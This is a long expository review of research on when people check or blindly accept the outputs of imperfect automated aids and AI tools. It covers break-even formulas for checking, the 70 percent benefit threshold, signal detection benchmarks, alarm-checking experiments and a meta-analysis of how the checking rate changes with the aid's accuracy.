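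A check also provides information about the system's accuracy, which can be worth more than catching a single error. Suppose a firm buys a tool that has a 90 percent chance of being 99.9 percent accurate and a 10 percent chance of being only 85 percent accurate. Its expected accuracy is 98.4 percent, so under the formula, staff should skip every check if an error costs 100 dollars. But if the tool is only 85 percent accurate, accepting 1,000 answers unchecked will cost the firm about 13,000 dollars more than checking them all. Checking the first 20 answers costs only 40 dollars and has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one error if the tool is 85 percent accurate, compared with 2 percent if it is 99.9 percent accurate. The early checks are well worth making, and occasional later ones may be too, since an update can change a system's accuracy.

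People who accept answers blindly learn less, because they notice only the errors that emerge without checking. In Zerhoudi's simulation, an unverified answer has 0.3 of the weight of a verified one when the simulated person revises their trust in a source. That number is an assumption, but it is surely right to give unverified answers less weight. Uneventful experience can also teach people the wrong lesson. Aerossurance describes a near miss in 2015 at Bessacarr, in northern England. A track crew had walked back from their work site while trains were still running. Nothing had happened, so after lunch they assumed it would be safe to do it again. If a walk like that is dangerous one time in a hundred, the crew can learn almost nothing about the risk from a single safe trip.

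The burden of checking also varies, because each check leaves less attention for the next. In Zerhoudi's simulation, the simulated people had limited effort that recovered between sessions, and they verified 34.5 percent of answers, compared with 70.2 percent without the limit. Someone who can check only a few answers should choose those where checking is most useful, and may reasonably accept others that would be worth checking on a quieter day.

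### When someone else bears the cost of an error

Gemma Innes-Jones, a consultant whose work Aerossurance discusses, recommends replacing talk of complacency with the question of whether the person failed to perceive the risk or perceived it and tolerated it. In the formula, someone who fails to perceive a risk has overestimated p or underestimated L, while someone who tolerates it may know both numbers and have little to lose personally.

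Suppose an error costs 100 dollars, of which the employee who let it through bears 10 and the employer bears 90. Each check takes effort that the employee values at 2 dollars. The employee breaks even on checking when the machine is 80 percent accurate, but the employee and employer together break even at 98 percent. Between those levels, the employee does best to stop checking, even though the errors cost more in total than the checks would.

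Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, develop a fuller model of this conflict. A worker can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI system without checking, or hand it over and check the result with as much effort as seems worthwhile. A worker who finds an error does the task again by hand. The worker's net gain from checking with effort s is

(1 − p<sub>a</sub>) × [(b + ℓ)p<sub>w</sub> − C<sub>w</sub>] × φ(s) − C<sub>v</sub>(s).

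Here p<sub>a</sub> is the AI's accuracy, φ(s) is the chance that the check finds an error, and C<sub>v</sub>(s) is the effort the check takes. The expression in square brackets is what the worker gains by redoing a task that the AI got wrong. The worker gains b from success and loses ℓ from failure, so the stake is b + ℓ. The redone task succeeds with probability p<sub>w</sub> and takes effort C<sub>w</sub>. If we write p for p<sub>a</sub>, L for the expression in brackets, d for φ(s) and c for C<sub>v</sub>(s), the formula becomes (1 − p)dL − c, the same comparison as before.

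The institution applies the same kind of formula with different stakes. In the illustrative values that Huang and colleagues use, the AI is right 65 percent of the time and the worker 75 percent. The worker's stake is 14 units and the institution's is 26, and the institution counts only 30 percent of the worker's effort. If a worker needs 2.5 units of effort to do the task by hand, giving it to the AI without checking the result saves that effort but lowers the chance of success by ten points. For the worker, that is a loss of 1.4 units, which leaves a net gain of 1.1. The institution loses 2.6 units from the extra failures and gains 0.75 from the saved effort, for a net loss of 1.85.

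The worker and the institution also disagree about who should check. With the same values, this worker has no reason to check unless a full-effort check would find more than about 26 percent of the AI's errors. The institution would want at least some checking from anyone who could find more than about 4 percent.

A more accurate AI system can leave the institution worse off. Consider a fast worker who is bad at spotting errors and needs only 1 unit of effort to do the task by hand. If the AI is 65 percent accurate, handing the task over would save that 1 unit but lose 1.4 units through the lower chance of success, so the worker does it by hand and succeeds 75 percent of the time. If the AI improves to 70 percent, the loss falls to 0.7 units, and the worker hands the task over. The success rate drops to 70 percent, and the institution is 1 unit worse off than before. This happens even though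 the worker judges the AI's accuracy correctly and has no bias in its favor.

In this model, workers' gain or loss from delegating is proportional to the share of work they delegate, so they do best to delegate everything or nothing. They therefore switch abruptly between doing the task by hand and delegating it. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that rises increasingly steeply with the share delegated, some workers delegate only part of their work and the change becomes smoother.

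They also show how to estimate the model's quantities from data, using a clinician who diagnosed 38 patient cases with and without AI. The clinician got 17 cases fully right alone and 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 14. Using the AI cut the time per case by about a third. From these numbers they estimate that the clinician caught only 9 percent of the AI's errors and would have done better to work alone. A difference of two cases could easily be due to chance, and they offer the exercise as an illustration, not as a test of the model.

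An institution that can observe checking can pay workers for it directly, and in the model this leads more of them to check. Rewarding success is less dependable because the same bonus affects workers differently depending on how fast they work and how well they spot errors.

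## The 70 percent figure of 2007 and what it measures

In a 2007 review, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled 20 laboratory studies of whether people do a job better with an imperfect diagnostic aid than without one. A diagnostic aid judges the state of something, such as whether an engine is failing, and leaves the response to a person. The studies gave 35 data points, each comparing performance with an aid of known accuracy to performance with no aid.

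Wickens and Dixon fitted a straight line to these points, relating the aid's accuracy to the gain or loss in performance. The line rose with accuracy and crossed from loss to gain near 70 percent. On average, people did worse with an aid less than about 70 percent accurate than with no aid.

Accuracy explained 41 percent of the variation in gains and losses, which is a strong relationship for such a mixed set of tasks. The other 59 percent came from everything else, including task difficulty, participants' skill and chance, so the crossing is only a rough estimate. An aid that is right 65 percent of the time could easily help in one job, while one that is right 75 percent of the time could do harm in another.

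### Doing worse with an aid than alone

The 70 percent figure is the accuracy above which an aid improves performance, so it doesn't measure how often people checked the aid. Suppose an inspector working alone judges 80 of every 100 parts correctly. The inspector then gets an aid that is 65 percent accurate, accepts its answers without checking on 60 parts, and judges the other 40 without it. That gives 39 correct answers on the first 60 parts and 32 on the rest, for a total of 71, which is 9 fewer than the inspector would get without the aid.

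More generally, let h be the person's accuracy alone, a the aid's accuracy, and f the share of cases in which the person follows the aid blindly. If the person can't tell which outputs are doubtful, their accuracy with the aid is

fa + (1 − f)h = h + f(a − h).

The aid helps if a is greater than h and does harm if it is less, whatever the value of f. An inspector who follows the aid on 10 percent of parts has the same benefit accuracy, 80 percent, as one who follows it on 90 percent, but the second gains or loses nine times as much. So the crossing that Wickens and Dixon found could have come from people who checked almost everything or almost nothing. The crossing at 60 to 70 percent in studies that counted checks looks similar but is a separate finding.

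Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, write that people depend on an aid less as its accuracy falls, but may keep depending on it below about 75 percent, even when they would do better to ignore it. They cite the 2007 review for the 75 percent figure, along with an earlier study by Maltz and Shinar, so it is not an independent estimate.

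An experiment with two 60-percent-accurate aids shows this dependence and its limits. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students keep a target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. In the 80 trials that counted, the gauge went out of range 40 times. One aid flagged all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect, and the screen flashed red after every wrong answer.

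Students with no aid were right roughly 93 percent of the time, if we convert their detection score to a percentage. From the published response rates, we calculate about 82 percent for students whose aid gave false alarms and 89 percent for those whose aid missed failures. Only the false-alarm group did significantly worse than students with no aid. The two aided groups combined also did worse than unaided students at the joystick task.

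Students whose aid gave false alarms went along with 35 percent of them, so they were still depending on a poor aid. Students with the other aid accepted only 5 percent of its wrong silences, which means they were almost always reading the gauge for themselves. They lost accuracy in a different way, by reporting failures that hadn't happened in 18 percent of the trials where the aid was correctly silent.

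### Skill and workload

The formula puts the crossing at the person's own accuracy, h. An aid that is right 75 percent of the time should help a novice who is right 65 percent of the time and hurt a specialist who is right 95 percent of the time, if the specialist ever follows it blindly. According to Schuler, Dzindolet and colleagues define misuse similarly, as trusting an aid that is less accurate than you are. The students in Skitka's flight simulation also fit the pattern. They got about 84 percent of events right alone and did better with an aid that was right 88 percent of the time. If the participants in the 20 studies had been much better at their tasks, the crossing would probably have been above 70 percent.

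Being busy should make people less accurate on their own, which lowers the crossing. It should also give them a reason to follow the aid more often, which raises f and so increases both the gain above the crossing and the loss below it.

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tested failure alerts under light and heavy workloads. They had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone, search for targets and watch gauges for ten system failures. Some pilots had no alerts, and the others had alerts that were either perfect or 60 percent accurate. The workload was heavy when a failure occurred while a pilot was inspecting a target.

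| | No aid | Perfect alerts | 60% accurate, mostly false alarms | 60% accurate, mostly misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Failures detected when not busy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Response time when not busy | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Share of looking time spent on the gauges when not busy | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |

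Even the 60 percent alerts were useful when the pilots had time to spare, because they responded sooner and still caught every failure. But the same alerts did serious harm under heavy workload. Being busy had barely lowered the unaided detection rate, so the aids were still being compared with pilots who caught 92 percent of failures alone. If workload had cut that rate to 40 percent, both aids might have looked helpful.

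Pilots did badly with the aid that gave mostly false alarms because those alarms had made them slow to respond, which the simple formula leaves out. Busy pilots took 16 seconds on average to look at the gauges after an alert, against 4.5 seconds with the perfect aid, and then seem to have spent several more seconds making sure. Blind acceptance can hardly explain the 42 percent, because the aid missed only one failure in ten, so pilots who responded to every alert would have caught most failures.

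Eye tracking showed that pilots whose aid mostly missed failures looked at the gauges more than pilots with no aid did, yet they detected fewer failures when busy. Each group had only about ten pilots, so the exact percentages could easily differ in another sample.

Two aids with the same overall accuracy can therefore do different amounts of harm, but researchers have not settled which kind of error is worse. False alarms did more damage in both of these experiments. But Wickens and Colcombe found that pilots were more accurate with collision alerts that gave four false alarms for every miss than with alerts that gave equal numbers of each. Bartlett's doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), found no sign that false alarms were worse than misses in simulated baggage screening with a 95-percent-accurate aid.

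### Poor use of accurate aids

In principle, an aid that does better than chance never has to make anyone less accurate, because a person can treat its answer as one more piece of evidence. Suppose someone must judge whether a speckled image contains more orange or more blue. If the aid indicates orange, they should answer orange on a weaker impression of orange than usual, and if it indicates blue, they should require a stronger one. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, describe this as using two cutoffs, one for each answer the aid can give.

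Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling two uncertain things apart, gives the right distance to move the cutoff. If both colours are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad, the distance is

ln(a/(1 − a)) / d′,

where d′ ("d-prime") measures how well the person can tell the two apart alone. It is 0 for someone who is guessing and about 2 for someone who is right 84 percent of the time. The cutoff should move further for a more accurate aid and less for a more skilled person. As *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows, the weight a person should give the aid shrinks towards zero as their own ability grows.

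Here is what the formula implies for a person who is right 84.1 percent of the time alone:

| Aid's accuracy (and the result of copying it) | Best possible result with the aid |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 84.6% |
| 70% | 86.1% |
| 85% | 90.7% |
| 93% | 94.7% |
| 96% | 96.6% |

Real people fall well short of this. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, ran three experiments with the orange and blue images and 113 participants in total. They told participants that the aid was right 93 percent of the time, showed its answer before each image, and said after each trial whether the participant had been correct. Participants were right on 84 or 85 percent of trials alone and about 90 percent with the aid. They would have scored about 93 percent by copying the aid every time.

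The aid helped, but participants would have done better if they had accepted all its answers without looking at the image themselves. They overruled too many correct answers, and on average they moved their cutoffs only about half as far as they should have. In two of the experiments the aid also showed how strong its evidence was, which could have helped participants decide when to defer, but they did no better with this information. Awarding points for correct answers made no clear difference either.

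Bartlett and McCarley found two explanations that fit the data about equally well. Everyone may move their cutoff in the right direction but not far enough. Or each person may defer to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, a share that varies evenly across people from almost none to almost all, in which case the average describes hardly anyone. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the first explanation because it seems unlikely that people would have no common tendency.

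They then varied the aid's accuracy in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2021). Aids that were 85 or 96 percent accurate improved people's judgements, but one that was 60 percent accurate did not. Yet people came close to making the best possible use of the 60 percent aid and fell far short with the more accurate ones. The table above shows why. A 60 percent aid can add only half a percentage point, so people lose almost nothing by ignoring it, but they lose more than 12 points by ignoring a 96 percent aid.

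Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, also varied the difficulty of the task, with 127 participants. People fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most accurate and when the task was hardest, which is when they had most to gain from deferring. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports clear benefits from aids on hard tasks. People still get less out of the aid than they could.

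The pattern appears in many kinds of task. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found it in face matching and lists earlier examples from visual search, target detection and estimating numbers. Bartlett's thesis also tried presenting the aid's confidence as ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions, but people still used the aid inefficiently. People may combine evidence better with each other. According to *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an abstract of a conference talk, pairs of people were substantially more efficient than people with an aid.

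These results seem to contradict the cockpit simulations, in which people trusted accurate machines too much. The difference probably lies in what checking required. Bartlett and McCarley's participants had only one task, and the evidence appeared in front of them. Students flying a simulator had to neglect another task to look at a gauge, but could usually read it correctly. People plausibly rely too much on their own judgement when checking is easy and their judgement is poor, and too little when checking is a burden. But no experiment described here varied only the burden of checking, so this explanation remains a guess.

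### How the figure has fared

Later results are broadly compatible with a crossing near 70 percent, but they don't show exactly where it is. Bartlett and McCarley's 2021 experiment found no benefit at 60 percent and a clear one at 85. *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* tested alarms that sometimes missed faults, at four levels of accuracy from 68.75 to 93.75 percent. All four improved monitoring compared with no alarm. At the lowest level, however, people put more effort into dividing their attention, and their relative performance on another task declined. Whether an alarm at that level is above or below its benefit accuracy depends on how much the other task matters.

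Researchers have sometimes drawn conclusions from the figure that it can't support. In 2005, Wickens and colleagues cited an earlier version of the review as showing that automation is no longer useful below about 70 percent reliability. But their own pilots, when they weren't busy, had responded to failures more than twice as fast with alerts that were 60 percent reliable. Bartlett and McCarley cite the 2007 review to support the claim that people underuse imperfect aids, but a regression on performance can't show that by itself, because a small gain may mean that people ignored a good aid or that they followed a mediocre one.

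*Transparent systems, opaque results* summarizes a more recent model by Wickens that explicitly compares the aid with the unaided person. In this model, how much people depend on an aid varies with its accuracy, the difficulty of the problem, how well they understand what the aid is doing, and whether it recommends an action or only gives a diagnosis. The model predicts that depending on the aid improves the joint result when the aid performs better than the person would alone, and it does not treat 70 percent as a special threshold.

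## Experiments that counted checks, 2010 to 2024

To find out when people stop checking, an experimenter has to give them something to check and record whether they check it. Few researchers have done this, and much of the evidence comes from one group at the Technical University of Berlin. Their work grew out of the simpler question of what people do with an unreliable alarm that they can only obey or ignore.

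In 1995, Bliss and two colleagues gave people alarms that were genuine 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. According to Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, most participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were genuine, which psychologists call probability matching. When most alarms are genuine, responding to all of them is more accurate. If 75 percent are genuine and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones, someone who responds to every alarm is right 75 percent of the time, while someone who responds to a random 75 percent of them is right only 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Only about one participant in ten used the more accurate rule of responding to all alarms when most were genuine and to none when most were false.

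In 2003, Bliss reviewed seven earlier experiments and found that at most 12 percent of people treated all alarms alike when they could check whether an alarm was genuine, compared with up to 52 percent when they couldn't. The review covered only alarms that were right 50 to 75 percent of the time, and many alarms in real use are false far more often.

### A chemical plant with a button for checking

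Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek tested a much wider range, in four experiments with 256 people. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant, solving subtraction problems to order chemicals while about six containers of finished product a minute passed an inspection station. An automatic monitor showed a red light for containers it classified as faulty and a green light for the rest, and the participant either sent each container for rework or let it pass. A correct decision earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 2, and each correct order earned 1.5.

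The monitor was equally good at its job in every group. It caught 80 percent of faulty containers and gave false alarms on 40 percent of good ones. The experimenters varied only the share of containers that were faulty, which changed how far people could trust each light. In this table, the last two columns follow from the other figures:

| Faulty containers | Red light correct | Green light correct | Overall accuracy | Red lights per 100 containers |
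| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 10% | 98% | 61% | 42 |
| 18% | 30% | 93% | 64% | 47 |
| 33% | 50% | 86% | 67% | 53 |
| 54% | 70% | 72% | 71% | 62 |
| 81% | 90% | 41% | 76% | 72 |

Each participant worked at one of the five levels. They practised on 100 containers with feedback, and the experimenters then told them exactly how many errors of each kind the monitor made.

The 56 people in the first experiment could not check whether an alarm was genuine. When 70 or 90 percent of alarms were genuine, 16 of the 21 participants responded to almost every alarm. In the three groups with less accurate alarms, the average response rate rose with accuracy and looked much like probability matching, but this average was misleading. Of the 35 people in these groups, 16 ignored at least nine alarms in ten, three responded to nearly all of them, and only 16 fell in between.

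In the second experiment, 80 new participants had a "check" button that always revealed whether the container was faulty. A check took about eight seconds, including several clicks and a two-second wait, and participants couldn't work on their orders during that time.

In an experiment by Manzey and colleagues, checking was the most common response to alarms that were 10, 30, 50 or 70 percent accurate, with no significant difference among the four levels. Checking fell significantly only at 90 percent, where following the alarm without checking became the most common response. At that level, only four or five of the 16 participants followed nearly every alarm. The others followed between 23 and 82 percent and checked the rest. The researchers had expected people to check most when alarms were right half the time, and least when they were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The results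 matched this prediction only in the upper half of the accuracy range.

More surprisingly, participants almost always checked the alarms that were right 10 percent of the time, but usually followed those that were right 90 percent of the time. A person can be 90 percent sure that the first kind of alarm is false and just as sure that the second is true, and the points for each kind of mistake were the same. Nobody in the 10 percent group ignored nearly all the alarms, though that had been a common choice when people couldn't check.

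Manzey and colleagues suggest two reasons. Participants, who played plant operators, may have felt that missing a fault was worse than reworking a good container, regardless of how the experiment awarded points. Or people may find it easier to forgive themselves for acting on a false alarm than for ignoring a true one. The second reason would apply well beyond alarms, for example to a driver who takes a wrong turn because the navigation system suggested it. The design also made false alarms unusually easy to deal with, since responding took a couple of clicks, far less effort than evacuating a building.

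The first two experiments used the same tasks, so comparing them gives a rough estimate of whether checking improved people's scores. In the three groups with the least accurate alarms, people who could check placed about 14 fewer orders per block of 100 containers than people who couldn't, a loss of 21 points. At 10 percent accuracy, someone who ignored every alarm would have judged about 90 percent of them correctly, while participants who could check judged about 98 percent correctly. That is three or four extra correct decisions, worth about 13 points, so they probably lost a little by checking. At 50 percent accuracy, the same calculation gives a gain of roughly 80 points. The comparison is between different people, so the exact figures mean little, but checking seems to have been well worth the effort at 50 percent accuracy and slightly wasteful at 10 percent.

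The number of alarms, rather than their accuracy, may have led some participants to check a smaller share of them at 90 percent. More containers were faulty in that group, so the red light came on 72 times per 100 containers, against 42 in the 10 percent group. Checking every alarm would have taken nearly ten minutes of a 13-minute block, compared with under six minutes in the 10 percent group. To separate the two explanations, the experimenters would have had to keep the number of alarms the same at every level.

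### Longer checks and more work

In the third experiment, 60 participants had to inspect pressure as well as temperature, which made checking slower. A full check took about 14 seconds. Manzey and colleagues expected this to discourage checking, especially when the alarms were almost always false. Participants did check slightly less than in the second experiment, but the pattern across accuracy levels was the same. Checking was the most common response up to 70 percent accuracy and fell clearly at 90 percent.

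The longer check seems to have had little effect on participants' other work. They placed 59 orders on average, the same as people in the first block of the second experiment. They may have worked faster between checks, or used time they would otherwise have wasted. If so, nearly doubling the time per check lost them few extra points, and they had little reason to change how often they checked. The result may not mean that people don't care how much effort a check takes.

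The fourth experiment, with another 60 participants, went back to the eight-second check but added a third task, replacing coolant by opening and closing valves in a set order. The added task changed behaviour much more. Following the alarm was now the most common response at 70 percent accuracy as well as at 90, and checking remained the most common only at 30 and 50 percent. At 10 percent, people began to ignore alarms again, and three of the 12 participants in that group ignored more than nine in ten.

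Manzey and colleagues describe this as an effect of workload, and the participants were certainly busier. But each check also made them give up more points. The average participant earned about 163 points from the coolant task and the orders together, compared with about 88 from the orders alone in the third experiment, so the eight seconds spent on a check were worth nearly twice as many points. The break-even formula implies that people should stop checking at a lower accuracy when a check means giving up more points, and the participants did. We can't tell from the experiment whether they were overloaded or making a reasonable trade.

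Ignoring an alarm that is right 30 percent of the time carries the same risk of error as following one that is right 70 percent of the time, but participants checked the 30 percent alarms significantly more, even when they were busy.

### When the system stays silent

People also had to decide whether to check a green light, and small changes in its accuracy affected how often they did. In the second experiment, participants hardly ever checked a green light that was right 98 percent of the time, but checked about 40 percent of the time when it was right 93 percent of the time. The less accurate monitor missed about four faulty containers in every 100 that went by, compared with about one for the more accurate monitor.

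With the third task added, the same change raised checking only from zero to about 9 percent. Even participants whose green light was right 72 percent of the time checked only about 30 percent of the time. At 93 percent accuracy, busy people checked less than a quarter as often as people with more time.

Gérard and Manzey had reported a similar sensitivity in 2010. According to Schuler, their participants followed alarms without checking about 25 percent less often when alarm accuracy fell from 90 to 70 percent. Their unchecked acceptance of silence dropped by the same amount when the accuracy of silence as a sign that nothing was wrong fell only five points, from 98 to 93 percent. Gérard and Manzey attributed this to the participants' wish to avoid missing a fault.

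These comparisons have a weakness, because groups with a less accurate green light had more accurate alarms. People with the 93 percent green light, for example, had more accurate alarms than people with the 98 percent one. *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, by Wiczorek and Meyer, offers a cleaner test. In it, 72 students looked for the number 3 in a blurry picture of nine digits, with an automated cue that indicated "target" or "no target". The picture vanished after one second. Students could answer at once or give up 2 points to see it for another three seconds. They won 10 points for a correct answer and lost 10 for a wrong one.

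In one group, both cues were right 80 percent of the time, but participants re-checked "no target" more often than "target". Across all groups, participants re-checked more when the experimenters called the task cancer screening than when they called it sorting two types of tissue. The description mattered mainly for a system that gave many false alarms. Wiczorek and Meyer had meant the tissue version to make the two answers equivalent, but one kind of picture still contained a 3 and the other didn't. Participants may therefore have treated the task as a search in which they could miss something.

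People can also check on a silent alarm without pressing a button, by watching the instruments themselves. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, in *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, tracked the eyes of 65 engineering students during three ten-minute blocks of an updated version of the gauge, joystick and fuel simulation from the early 1990s. Participants had to find and reset faulty gauges, and a red alert signalled most of the faults. The alarm gave no false alerts but missed 5, 4, 2 or 1 of the 16 faults in each block, depending on the group, which made it 68.75, 75, 87.5 or 93.75 percent accurate. A fifth group had no alarm. This is very probably the same experiment as in *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, which found benefits from alarms at all four accuracy levels.

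Onnasch and colleagues asked whether people rely on an alarm in proportion to its accuracy or make an all-or-nothing choice. Students with the two most accurate alarms spent a small, steady share of their time looking at the gauges. The 75 percent group looked somewhat longer. The 68.75 percent group looked about as long as people with no alarm, and in both of those groups the share grew from block to block. Onnasch and colleagues conclude that people adjust gradually to differences in accuracy above a critical level, somewhere between 68.75 and 75 percent, and that below it an alarm does not reduce the attention they give the gauges.

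The evidence for such a level is thin. Each group had 13 people, and the conclusion depends on the similarity between two of the groups. The share of time spent looking at the gauges changed differently from group to group, but the share of separate glances at them did not differ significantly. The students caught 75 percent of the faults that the least accurate alarm missed and 51 percent of those that the most accurate one missed, seemingly because they watched the gauges less. That difference was not statistically significant either, but the most accurate alarm missed only three faults per person, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real effect.

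As in the 1993 gauge experiments, accuracy here means the share of faults caught, and faults were brief. Silence therefore correctly indicated that there was no fault at least 90 percent of the time even in the 68.75 percent group, and about 98 percent of the time in the best group. That is close to the range in which the Berlin participants began to check green lights. Both results suggest that people with time to spare respond to differences in how often silence is right, even when it is right well over 90 percent of the time.

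### Pooling the experiments

Schuler's meta-analysis comes closest to offering a single switching accuracy. Schuler and an assistant screened more than 20,000 records for experiments in which people did at least two tasks at once and used an imperfect system that gave yes-or-no diagnoses. They kept 22 studies and fitted straight lines relating the system's accuracy to how people responded:

| | Blind acceptance | Checking |
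| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarms: average rate | 44% | 59% |
| Alarms: change per 10 points of accuracy | up 7.4 points | down 5.2 points |
| Alarms: data | 93 points from 12 articles | 21 points from 3 articles |
| Silence: average rate | 60% | 35% |
| Silence: change per 10 points of accuracy | up 8.9 points | down 9.0 points |
| Silence: data | 82 points from 9 articles | 20 points from 2 articles |

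The lines for blind acceptance and checking cross near 70 percent for alarms and 60 percent for silence. Schuler calls this the choice threshold.

The directions of the slopes are believable because they agree with the individual experiments. The crossing points are much less certain. Schuler gives no margin of error for them, and the checking lines depend on very few sources, perhaps even fewer than the table suggests. Manzey and colleagues ran three experiments with a check button, each at five accuracy levels, and Gérard and Manzey used five levels in 2010. Together these give 20 data points, exactly the number behind the line for silence. Schuler doesn't list which articles supplied those points, but the match suggests that all 20 came from one laboratory's chemical plant. The 2010 experiment also closely resembles the second of the 2014 experiments, so some participants may appear twice.

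At least nine of the 12 articles behind the blind-acceptance line for alarms supplied no checking data, so that line and the checking line mostly describe different people doing different tasks. The point where they cross may therefore not show where people switch from one response to the other. If participants in one set of experiments were busier or had more at stake, the lines would cross somewhere else.

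A straight line also fits the best data poorly. In the second Berlin experiment, checking stayed about level from 10 to 70 percent accuracy and then dropped. A straight line through those points would slope down from the start, and where it met another line would depend partly on how many low-accuracy alarms the experimenters had included.

It is also doubtful that people need higher accuracy to stop checking alarms than to stop checking silence. If the switch came at 70 percent for alarms and 60 percent for silence, then at 65 percent accuracy people would tend to check alarms but accept silence. Wiczorek and Meyer found the opposite tendency when both kinds of cue were 80 percent accurate. Their participants had only one task, which may explain the difference, but their result is another reason not to assume that the ten-point gap holds for people in general.

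Overall accuracy did not predict checking, which Schuler attributes to the small number of studies. If the data came from the Berlin experiments, their design would be enough to explain the result. Overall accuracy there ranged only from 61 to 76 percent, and as it rose, alarms became more trustworthy and silence less so. People therefore checked alarms less and silence more, and these changes would largely have cancelled out.

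### Checks that cost more than they saved

Schuler's own experiment is independent of the Berlin data. In it, 125 students did a joystick task and looked for threats in drone images. On average, checking an alarm lost them more points than it could save. Unlike the Berlin participants, these students did not know the aid's accuracy in advance and had to learn it from feedback after each of 100 trials.

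There were five groups of 25, with alarms that were right between 18 and 67 percent of the time. In the last quarter of the session, they responded to alarms as follows:

| Alarms correct | Checked | Followed blindly | Ignored | People who nearly always checked | People who nearly always followed | People who nearly always ignored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18% | 59% | 6% | 36% | 10 | 0 | 6 |
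| 33% | 54% | 18% | 28% | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| 46% | 65% | 29% | 5% | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| 57% | 40% | 53% | 7% | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 67% | 44% | 54% | 2% | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Participants were still checking between 40 and 65 percent of alarms at the end. They could hardly have known the exact cost, which Schuler calculated afterwards and found to be higher than planned. They may also have cared about finding threats for its own sake or disliked being wrong, attitudes that would be welcome in a real surveillance job.

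By the end of the session, blind acceptance overtook checking at between 46 and 57 percent accuracy, well below the 70 percent from the meta-analysis. In the first quarter, checking was more common than blind acceptance at all five accuracy levels.

Across the whole session, though, the accuracy of alarms only weakly predicted how often people checked them, and the effect was not statistically significant. The responses of people who didn't check varied much more with accuracy. They mostly ignored the least accurate alarms and almost always followed the most accurate ones. Researchers who recorded only how often people obeyed the alarms would have found a strong effect of accuracy and might have mistaken it for a decline in checking.

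The results for silences show no clear accuracy level above which people stopped checking. In the last quarter, participants checked 31 percent of silences when silences were right 82 percent of the time, 66 percent when they were right 87 percent of the time, and 33 percent when they were right 96 percent of the time. The middle group also had alarms that were right only 46 percent of the time, and Schuler suggests that such unreliable alarms left these people so unsure of the aid that they checked everything. Chance may also have contributed, since a group of 25 can easily include an unusual number of habitual checkers. In this group, 17 people nearly always checked silences in the first quarter, and 12 still did in the last.

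Schuler also reanalysed an earlier experiment with the same drone task, in which each of 60 people used two aids, and found that they checked the more accurate aid's alarms less. Because the same people used both aids, differences between groups can't explain this result. In the second half of each session, participants checked about 69 percent of alarms from the aid whose alarms were right 54 percent of the time, and about 42 percent from the aid whose alarms were right 78 percent of the time. They accepted about 26 percent of the less accurate aid's alarms without checking, compared with about 55 percent of the more accurate aid's.

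### Where following overtakes checking

Each experiment brackets the accuracy at which following an alarm became more common than checking it:

| Experiment | Highest level at which checking was more common | Lowest level at which following was more common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manzey and colleagues, 8-second check | 70% | 90% |
| Manzey and colleagues, 14-second check | 70% | 90% |
| Manzey and colleagues, 8-second check and a third task | 50% | 70% |
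| Schuler, last quarter of the session | 46% | 57% |
| Schuler's reanalysis, second half | 54% | 78% |

No single accuracy fits every row. The switch came above 70 percent in the two calmer versions of the chemical plant task and below 57 percent in Schuler's drone task, where participants had a lot to lose by leaving the joystick. The break-even formula roughly predicts this order. But the accuracy levels tested are too far apart to locate any of the switches precisely, and the drone and chemical plant tasks differed in many other ways. The highest alarm accuracy in any row is 90 percent, and at that level most participants in the second Berlin experiment still checked some alarms. It is unknown how many would keep checking at 99 percent.

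The averages in these rows also combine people who behaved very differently. When 67 percent of alarms were right, seven of Schuler's 25 participants checked nearly all of them, seven followed nearly all of them, and 11 did some of each. In the reanalysis, when 54 percent of alarms were right, 29 of the 60 participants nearly always checked them and six nearly always followed them. At 78 percent, 19 nearly always checked and 15 nearly always followed. Some of the fall in the average came from people giving up constant checking, and some from people who already checked only part of the time. Finding the accuracy at which a particular person stops checking would require testing that person at many levels. Manzey and colleagues tested each person at one level, as did Schuler in the main experiment, and the reanalysis covers only two.

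## How users learn a system's accuracy, and what one error changes

People respond to the accuracy they believe a system has, which may be far from its real accuracy. They learn how accurate it is mainly from the errors they notice, and to notice an error they usually have to check the output or get feedback from someone who knows the right answer. Participants in the chemical plant and drone experiments received such feedback, but clerks who use invoice software and people who ask chatbots for facts rarely get it.

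### What 20 checks can show

If each check shows for certain whether an answer is right, a user who checks 20 answers from a system that is 95 percent accurate has a 36 percent chance (0.95<sup>20</sup>) of finding no errors. For a system that is 99 percent accurate, the chance is 82 percent. The less accurate system makes five times as many errors, but a user who finds none in 20 checks could easily be using either one.

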